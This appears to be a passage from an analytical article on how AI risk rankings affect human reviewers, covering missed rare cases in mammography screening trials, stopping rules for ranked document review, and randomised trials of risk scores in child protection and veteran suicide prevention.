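Putting the most worrying cases first makes the apparently harmless ones wait longer in a radiology queue. It can also lead a reviewer to miss a positive case that the AI has ranked low, either by overlooking it when they reach it or by never opening it.

### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. Later studies found it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers on mammograms.

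Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and describes it as stubborn. In one set of experiments summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, but it also caused more false alarms. It inserted short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

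Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One theory is that people who rarely see a target are just as able to recognise it, but stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

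Sorting cases by risk creates a long stretch of the list where positives are much rarer than in an unsorted list. The Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10, shows how rare they can become. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the number of cancers found at each score among about the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the chance of cancer if a radiologist notices a mark that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it.

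| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Chance of cancer given the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | 9% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | 61% |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammography examinations an hour. At that speed, a radiologist would take about 100 hours to find one cancer in the lowest group.

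The last column also shows that a higher miss rate at the bottom of a list isn't always a mistake. A radiologist who recalls women with at least a 2% chance of cancer should act on the mark in the upper two groups and ignore it in the lowest. The radiologist will then miss some cancers in the lowest group that look like that mark, but catching each one would mean recalling hundreds of healthy women.

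This reasoning fails if the AI cannot detect the mark. Cancers with low scores are by definition the ones the AI did not recognise, so a mark it never learned to detect may be much stronger evidence of cancer among low-scored women than among women in general. A radiologist who discounts every mark equally because the score is low will then dismiss the cases that need a human reader.

### Reading order without risk sorting

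Reviewers who work down a sorted list reach the rare positives last, when they may also be tired. The CO-OPS trial tested whether mammogram readers become less alert as they work through a batch. Two people read each woman's mammograms in the English screening programme, and the trial randomly assigned each batch to be read by both in the same order or in opposite orders. It covered about 37,700 batches, typically of about 35 women, at 46 centres (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*). If alertness faded, opposite orders should have helped, because the two readers would then be least alert for different women.

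Reading the cases in opposite orders made no difference to how often pairs of readers found cancer. Among almost 1.2 million women, the pairs found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. As individual readers went through the cases, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% for the first case to 4.6% for the fortieth, but the share in whom they found cancer stayed the same.

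In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the same data over longer sessions and included cancers found within three years of screening. They found no drop in readers' sensitivity over 200 women read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. They also cite a Norwegian study in which, as a session went on, readers found about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases but also made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000.

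So putting a case late in the list seems to do little harm by itself, at least when readers choose their own pace and breaks. But each CO-OPS batch contained the women screened on one machine in one day, in no order of risk. Cancers were rare throughout, and about as common at the end as at the beginning. The trial therefore can't show what happens when cancers become rarer down the list, or when readers know that software has put the last cases there.

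### Readers who know that the AI sees nothing suspicious

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested the opposite extreme, a list in which cancer was very common. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI's score and its verdict of positive or negative.

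| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and her co-authors think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. The comparison with the original screening is imperfect, because the original radiologists had other information, such as biopsy history. If the explanation is right, radiologists reading the low-ranked cases in a sorted list should recall fewer women, both with and without cancer.

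The AI's effect is closer to what happens with low-ranked cases. Its cut-off had been set for ordinary screening, so it classified many of these images as negative. With AI, individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct, and in the other 57 the reader dismissed a cancer. In 161 of the 168, the reader had first given the image a 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so the AI mostly swayed readers who had doubts. After discussion between two readers, the team using AI missed 39 cancers that it had found without AI and found 16 that it had missed without it.

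Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because radiologists don't always give the same answer twice. But random variation doesn't explain why almost all the changes went in one direction. In real screening, a much larger share of the changes to "clear" would be correct, because nearly all the women screened are healthy. The experiment is still some of the clearest evidence that a reassuring AI result can make radiologists abandon a correct suspicion.

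When and how the computer gives its opinion may affect how many targets people miss. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets, with no more false alarms, when they searched the image themselves before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks were there from the start. *The message matters* reports that changes to a computer's yes-or-no recommendation also affect how well people detect rare cancers. Reviewers see a low rank before they see the case, so they don't get the protection of looking first.

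### MASAI: one reader or two

Readers in the MASAI trial saw the AI's score both in the worklist and beside the images, and the score was meant to influence them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) call the intended effect a "beneficial bias" in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. They wanted readers to know how common cancer was in each score group, so that readers would make fewer false recalls at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones.

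Only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10, the level that required a second reader. As a result, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Readers found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group.

The final results, published in January 2026, add the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) was 98.5% in both groups. The confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers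 had set in advance.

Interval cancers should have become more common if readers had often missed visible cancers because of a low score, but they did not. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole was safe, but weaker evidence about the low scores, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Extra cancers found there could have made up for some missed at lower scores. The AI did not score the control group's mammograms during the trial, so the published results can't show how many low-scored cancers two unaided readers would have found.

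The count of six cancers with scores of 1 to 7 also includes only those that a reader found, which can leave out many low-scoring cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which also used a score from 1 to 10, only 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7, compared with 109 of the 305 interval cancers (36%).

If MASAI's interval cancers followed the Norwegian pattern, about 29 of the 82 would have had scores of 1 to 7, a range in which screening found roughly eight cancers. This is a rough estimate, and most of the 29 would not be readers' mistakes. Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram or had not started to grow when it was taken. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening.

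MASAI's radiologists were told to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of them. Their willingness to dismiss a visible mark does not show that they search carefully when the AI has found nothing. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI-supported reading to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

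### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a warning

The German PRAIM study used flags at both ends of the risk scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed no flag at first. If the radiologist then judged the examination unsuspicious, a feature called the "safety net" displayed a warning with the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

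Two radiologists read each examination. Examinations where at least one reader used the AI software formed the AI group, and the rest formed the control group. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and recall rates were similar.

The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Because radiologists gave their own opinion first, the study can separate the AI's influence from their initial judgment, at least for these warnings. It can't yet show how often they were wrong to reject one, because the 1,156 rejected warnings may include cancers that will appear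 over the next few years.

The safety net responds only to examinations that the AI rates as highly suspicious, so it can't correct a wrong "normal" tag. Catching a cancer with that tag is up to the radiologists. The software also computed tags for the control group, so the two groups can be compared. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
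|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsied, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in tagged examinations only about half as often as those in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. They also recalled slightly more of these women than the control group did. This is evidence against over-reliance on the tag as the explanation, because radiologists who trusted it too much should have recalled fewer. The numbers are small enough that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

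The groups also differed because radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and some read the "normal" ones with the AI software before switching to another program for the rest. The tag was visible in the worklist before they switched, so some readers in the control group may have seen it too. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for this behaviour, but the raw counts in the table are unadjusted.

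The AI software could also list only the "normal" examinations, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. With 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations, such a list would yield about one detected cancer per 7,700 examinations. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert. Some of that difference is probably justified, since images that software classifies as normal are often easy for people to read. The study had no reading times for the control group, so it can't show whether the tag made radiologists hurry.

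### Leaving the lowest-ranked cases unread

If radiologists find so little among the lowest-ranked cases, a hospital could save time by not reading them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The adjusted cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, reading the tagged examinations led to 1,905 recalls and 20 detected cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer, compared with seven for the group as a whole.

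How safe it looks to leave low-ranked cases unread depends on which cancers the researchers count. An early study in the table, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, tested two cut-offs.

| Unread examinations | Share of examinations | Share of cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Early study, low cut-off | 17% | 1% |
| Early study, higher cut-off | 47% | 7% |
| PRAIM's AI group, tagged "normal" | 59% | 1.2% of those found at screening |
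| Norway, scores of 1 to 7 | 73% of those without cancer | 2.7% of those found at screening, 10.8% of all |

In the Norwegian data, the share of cancers with low scores is four times as large when interval cancers are included. Radiologists had read the examinations for these added cancers and found nothing, so reading them was not enough to find the cancers. But a study that counts only cancers found at screening leaves out those that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked. PRAIM does not yet have figures for interval cancers.

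Yoon, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar policy in *Use of artificial intelligence in triaging of chest radiographs*, using X-rays from 1,964 outpatients. They counted the half with the lowest AI probability scores as negative, and radiologists read the upper half with the AI's help. Sensitivity was 83.5%, compared with 82.6% when radiologists read everything without AI, and specificity rose from 86.7% to 90.4%. The result supports the policy as a whole, but it doesn't show that the lower half was free of disease, because the AI's help with the upper half could have made up for positives missed in the lower half. Comparing the policy with AI-assisted reading of every X-ray would show how many positives were missed because the lower half went unread.

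Sorting made it easy to discard exactly half the X-rays, but the ranking could not show whether discarding half was safe. Another clinic with sicker patients could discard the same share and miss many more positive cases.

### Why a ranking cannot show where to stop

Lawyers face this problem when they search a large collection of emails and files for those relevant to a case. So do researchers who screen thousands of abstracts for a literature review. In both kinds of work, software can learn from the documents people have already judged and rank the rest by likely relevance. People then read from the top and stop partway.

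Reviewers usually aim for high recall, where recall is the share of all relevant documents that they find. To calculate it, they need to know how many relevant documents remain unread. They can't get that number from a ranking, which can look the same whether 10 or 1,000 relevant documents are left.

Reading does provide some absolute information. If 20 of the last 500 documents were relevant, the current yield is 4%, and reviewers can compare that with the minimum yield that justifies reading more. But they can't tell from that yield how many relevant documents are left. If 50,000 documents remain unread, reviewers have missed very few relevant ones if the yield drops to zero almost immediately, but about 2,000 if it stays near 4%.

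Calibrated probabilities would solve the problem, because their sum is the expected number of relevant documents left. However, small errors matter when so many documents are unread. If the average probability across 50,000 unread documents is 0.2% and the true rate is 0.4%, the sum is 100 but 200 relevant documents remain. An error of 0.2 percentage points would hardly matter for a single document, but here it halves the estimate. Reviewers therefore most need absolute probabilities at the bottom of the list, where those probabilities are also hardest to check.

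### Sampling the unread documents

A random sample of the unread documents can provide the missing number without any trust in the ranking or the probabilities. Suppose people read 300 of the 50,000 and find nothing relevant. If a share e of the unread documents were relevant, the chance of this result would be about (1 − e)^300. Setting that to 5% gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

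The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unread documents are relevant. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

One per cent still allows about 500 relevant documents among the 50,000. How serious that is depends on how many the reviewers have already found.

| Sample size, with nothing relevant found | Most relevant documents left (95% limit) | Lowest recall if 2,000 already found | Lowest recall if 200 already found |
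|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 500 | 80% | 29% |
| 600 | about 250 | 89% | 45% |
| 1,500 | about 100 | 95% | 67% |
| 3,000 | about 50 | 98% | 80% |

The same clean sample of 300 documents is fairly reassuring in a collection with thousands of relevant documents, but almost useless in one with a few hundred. These are worst cases, and the true number of relevant documents left may well be close to zero. But a team with 200 relevant documents that wants to be confident of 80% recall has to read 3,000 more documents, nearly all of them irrelevant.

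If the sample does contain relevant documents, the limit rises quickly. Three in a sample of 300 would suggest that 500 remain, with a 95% limit of about 1,300. Sampling also gives every document equal weight, so it can't rule out that an email that would decide the case is still unread.

In medicine, missed cases can also be found later, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. A cancer registry can then link them to the earlier mammogram, as in MASAI. An overlooked email usually stays overlooked, so lawyers depend much more on sampling.

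### Stopping rules

A simple rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, such as 200 in a row. If 1.5% of documents at that depth were relevant, a given run of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time. So such a run doesn't rule out a rate of 1.5%, which would mean 750 relevant documents among 50,000 if the rate stayed the same further down. The rate could even rise, because if the software has learned to recognise contracts but the case also depends on handwritten notes, the notes may all be near the bottom.

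Another rule uses a graph of relevant documents found against documents read. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens, and reviewers stop once it is flat enough. The rule adapts to the collection, but it has the same weakness. The curve can flatten because the software has run out of relevant documents that it recognises.

A third rule sets a target in advance. Reviewers first read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones, and hide those ten from the software. They then work down the software's ranking until they have found all ten again. If they have reached only a share r of the relevant documents, the chance that they have already reached all ten is about r^10. For 70% recall, this is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The rule therefore gives at least 70% recall about 97% of the time, however bad the ranking is, though a bad ranking makes the reviewers read more. The main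 drawback is the work of finding the ten documents, which takes about 1,000 random readings if 1% of the collection is relevant and about 10,000 if 0.1% is.

Reviewers can also combine the ranking with samples of the unread documents, and read on until a sample contains nothing relevant. But repeating the test until a sample is clean makes them stop too early more often than the 95% suggests. Suppose 1% of the unread documents are relevant and further reading barely changes this. Each new sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean sample in five attempts is 22%. To keep the total risk at 5%, reviewers who plan up to five tests could allow each a 1% risk, which would require samples of about 460.

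### Language models as screeners

A language model can read every document, including those that no reviewer reads. If it gives a yes-or-no answer for each document, it also sets the cut-off for relevance. Reviewers still don't know how many relevant documents it has rejected.

The model's own confidence is a poor guide to how many relevant cases remain among those ranked low or left unread. It was unreliable in the 2025 OLIVER study of abstract screening. Adding up stated probabilities can also give a badly wrong total, even with a leading model. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the sum was six times the number of problems the model solved. A similar error in the other direction would suggest that a pile of rejected documents contained almost no relevant ones when it contained more.

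Comparing documents in pairs doesn't help either, because it produces only a ranking. But checking a random sample of the rejected documents works for a language model just as it does for older software, as long as people do the checking. A second language model would be faster, but it may overlook the same kinds of document as the first, and the sample would then wrongly appear to contain nothing relevant.

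The people who judge the sample are searching for rare targets themselves. If they miss 30% of the relevant documents, as participants in Wolfe's experiment missed targets at 1% prevalence, then finding nothing in a sample of 300 limits the number left to about 710 (500 / 0.7) rather than 500. Reviewers could measure their miss rate by mixing in documents already known to be relevant. This would also make relevant documents more common in the sample, which should help people notice them. But the known documents are mostly ones that the software ranked highly, and they may be easier to recognise than those it missed, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.

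## Field trials of risk scores in child protection and suicide prevention

A child-protection office reads every report of possible maltreatment it receives but has the staff to investigate only some. Workers often have to choose within minutes, using a caller's account and any existing records on the family. Several American counties now give these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, and researchers have tested some of these scores on real families in randomised trials. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a much more selective ranking to decide which patients to contact about suicide risk.

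### From a probability to a score of 1 to 20

To produce a ventile score, developers train a model on past records to estimate the probability of a later event, usually a child's removal from home. They use the model's estimates for a past population of children to set the cut points between twenty bands. A new child's score is the number of the band that contains the model's estimate for that child, so a score of 20 means that the child's predicted risk is as high as that of the top 5% of the past population.

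The same score can stand for very different risks. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that scores newborns and offers the most intensive support to families with a score of 20. The table compares it with two Colorado tools that score children after someone reports a concern. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies the Douglas County tool, and *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of the other.

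| Tool | Children scored | Chance of removal at score 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Baby | All newborns | 19.9% by the third birthday |
| Douglas County | Children in maltreatment reports | 35% within two years |
| Grimon and Mills's trial | Children in maltreatment reports | 48% within two years |

The steps on the scale are also uneven. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the predicted chance of removal was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Each step added about 1 percentage point on average up to 15, and about 7 points after that. A worker who assumes that going from 19 to 20 adds only as much risk as going from 9 to 10 will underestimate the risk added by the higher step.

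Most reports concern a whole household, so these tools emphasise the highest score among its children. Each child has a 5% chance of scoring 20, so if two siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one scored 20 would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Siblings' scores are usually similar, which makes the real figure lower, but a household with a score of 20 is not necessarily in the top 5% of households.

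Allegheny County's first tool for screening child protection reports used two models, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home and the other the chance of another report, and staff saw the higher of the two ventiles. A score of 19 could therefore mean that a child was likely to enter foster care or only that someone was likely to report the child again. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the county later dropped the re-report model because its high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

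### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills's trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. They investigated about 30%.

The researchers randomly chose which households' scores would be available to workers, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. After a team heard the full allegation, one member looked up the score, which came from a model with an AUC of 0.76. The model used family records, mostly of earlier contact with child protection, and nothing from the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

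Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after the first report. This avoided a common problem in child-protection research, where the outcome is often another decision by the same agency.

| Hospital visits or admissions | Per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
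| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, but no single fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on this index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The paper reports a 21% fall in injury admissions, while an earlier version reported 29%. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

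Teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so the improvement did not come from more investigations. A high score is not always a reason to investigate, because the new allegation often matters more than the family's history, and the county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers also considered how much another investigation would help, which is closer to ranking by benefit than by risk.

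Teams did choose different families when the score was available. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower than without the score (p < 0.1). Among those they did investigate, the share in whom investigators found an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. The investigators did not normally see the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries.

Notes from the meetings give some idea of how the score helped. Teams that had the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that distinguish current events from a family's history. The score helped mostly in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. By summarizing the family's past, it may have left workers more time to think about the present allegation.

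Workers showed little sign of harmful under-reliance on the tool. Without it, children who had the highest score, 20, but whom the teams did not investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With it, they had harm 0.1 standard deviations above average, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.070). So when workers saw a score of 20 and still decided against investigating, they seem usually to have had good reasons. Grimon and Mills calculate that forcing teams to investigate more high-scoring children would probably have achieved little.

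### The score beside the probability

In the Colorado trial, the bottom-left corner of the screen also showed the probability of removal for each score. Workers knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but they appear to have discussed only the score itself, a number from 1 to 20.

Eiermann and colleagues saw the same thing in Douglas County, where they analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores. The screen showed both the score and the predicted removal rate, but workers talked only about the score. The workers found extreme scores informative and middling ones useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

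That reaction suggests that workers read the middle of the scale as doubt between "no" and "yes", when on a ventile scale it marks a typical child in the reference population. In an office that investigates 30% of reports, ranking by score alone would put the cutoff for investigation at about 15, so a 12 would count against investigating. Workers could also have chosen a removal probability above which a score favoured investigation, but Eiermann and colleagues found no sign in the transcripts that they did.

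The Douglas teams looked at the score after reaching a first view of the case, which makes it easier to see whether the score changed their minds. It clearly did so only twice, after scores of 16 and 20. When a score didn't match their view, workers usually found a reason to discount it, for example that it put too much weight on old events. Their reasons were often plausible, since the model had no information about the new report, but the transcripts can't show how often they were right.

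These observations suggest that professionals find a short relative score easier to talk about than a probability, and that a relative score can improve decisions even when people don't follow it mechanically. But neither study compared relative reports with absolute ones. In the juror experiments, each person saw one format. In Colorado, families had either both the score and the probability or neither.

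The layout may also explain why workers seemed to ignore the probability. In both counties the score was the most prominent number on the screen. If the screen had shown "14%" in large type and a small "15" in the corner, workers might have discussed the percentage instead. They may also have used the probabilities without mentioning them, or learned from them what a score of 15 meant and not needed to look again.

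It is also uncertain whether the particular number mattered. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, teams tried to see it but a temporary fault prevented them. Those children did about as well as the control group, which suggests that trying to look at the score was not enough to help. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any score, high or low, would have helped by drawing attention to the family's history.

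A direct test would assign some households to the score alone, some to the probability alone, some to both and some to neither. It would have to be large, because the Colorado trial was barely big enough to detect the difference between a score and no score. If the difference between two formats were half as large, detecting it equally well would take about four times as many children per group.

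### Northampton County and a county in the West

A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had different results. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some received a risk score with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

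The Northampton supervisors directed more help towards high scorers, while the Colorado teams did not investigate them more often. The two groups were making different decisions, so both responses could be sensible. The outcomes also differ. A child in foster care is away from the home that prompted the first report, so extra placements could reduce later reports even if they did not benefit the child. This problem affects Colorado's hospital records less. Baron and colleagues compared access to a score with no access, so their trial did not test whether a ventile or a probability works better.

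Evidence from a large county in the western United States is weaker but closer to a test of format. The county introduced a 1-to-20 score in December 2021, but because of a technical limitation, teams could see it in morning meetings and not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to estimate the score's effect. (Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.) They conclude that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of them to a less intrusive form of assessment, but found no increase in investigations of high-risk referrals.

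In the most heavily adjusted analysis, use of the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for low- and medium-risk referrals and 2 to 4 points lower for the rest. But in the unadjusted data from after the tool's introduction, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. The result therefore depends on which referrals the analysis includes and how it adjusts for differences between them. Unreliable timestamps also prevented a clean comparison of morning and afternoon meetings from before the tool was introduced.

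The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Workers may have learned from the score and applied those lessons without looking at it, or they may have kept opening the screen but paid less attention to it. A short trial could not show whether an improvement would last or was due to novelty.

The western county's screen also gave each score a category, from "very low" to "very high", and a colour, from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below each boundary, whose predicted risks were almost the same. Crossing from "high" to "very high" (orange to red) made an investigation more likely. Crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly made one less likely, and the other two boundaries had no clear effect. One odd result among four boundaries is a reason to doubt the others. The ventile could also change at a boundary,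 so the colour was not always the only difference. If the red category does have its own effect, families with nearly identical risks are being treated differently because of where the designers set the boundary.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016 and, unlike Colorado, attached an instruction to the highest scores. If a child's ventile for removal was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, although staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a later version in which the screener sees a ranking for most families but only a high-risk notice, with no number, for those in the mandatory range.

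The instruction seems to have had more effect than a score alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 58% of the reports in this top group before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. Colorado's teams, who had no such instruction, did not investigate high scorers more often. The counties differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black children and those involving White children, which had been about 11 percentage points, narrowed by about 3. This effect was strongest where the notice applied.

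A fault then created an unplanned test of over-reliance. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores based on incomplete family histories. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
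| All reports that the tool marked mandatory | 66% |
| Reports that it marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | about 30% |

Staff followed the tool less often when it was wrong. The families whose risk it had understated also seem to have needed help. When staff investigated such families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

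Staff decisions could have followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one even if nobody had noticed the fault. Staff still had the caller's account and the original records, and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they only needed to give weight to that evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff who start after the tool is introduced might do less well, because they may never learn to read the records without it.

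Staff could also have relied too much on the tool in some of these cases. They investigated 57% of the reports that it wrongly marked mandatory, compared with about 45% of all reports. They would have investigated many of them anyway, because a family wrongly given a score of 18 probably has a fairly high correct score too. The study has no decisions on the same reports from before anyone saw the score, so it can't show how many extra investigations the error caused.

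### REACH VET

The VA launched its suicide-prevention programme REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) in April 2017. Each month, a model estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flags those in the top 0.1%, about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* describes how local staff receive a list of these patients and clinicians then contact them and review their care.

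Patients in this group have a very high relative risk of suicide but a very low absolute risk. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* reports that this group's suicide rate is 30 times that of all VA patients. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, only 0.05% of the patients the model flagged (one in 2,000) died by suicide, and the model missed 98.1% of the suicides.

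These figures fit the monthly cycle. In 2021, 2,429 VA patients died by suicide, about 200 a month. If the list contained 1.9% of them, about four of its 6,800 names were among those 200 people. A group with 0.1% of the patients and 1.9% of the deaths has 19 times the average suicide rate, lower than the 30 times found in the earlier research. The ranking may have become less accurate, or the studies may have used different counting methods.

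Comparing REACH VET with Hello Baby shows how little a relative figure reveals about the absolute one.

| | Hello Baby | REACH VET |
|---|---|---|
| Share selected | Top 5% | Top 0.1% |
| Rate compared with the overall average | About 11 times | About 19 times |
| Share of the selected group with the outcome | 19.9% | 0.05% |
| Share of all outcomes in the selected group | 54% | 1.9% |

REACH VET's group is more exceptional than Hello Baby's by the relative measure. But a newborn in Hello Baby's top group is about 400 times as likely to experience the predicted outcome as a veteran in REACH VET's group, partly because the prediction covers three years instead of one month. Anyone who mistook the 99.9th percentile for a 99.9% probability would overestimate a veteran's risk about 2,000-fold.

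The main evaluation of REACH VET, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), studied 173,313 people before and after the programme began, without randomisation. The programme was associated with fewer non-fatal suicide attempts but not with fewer suicides, as Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) note in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*. The analysis of deaths covered only six months.

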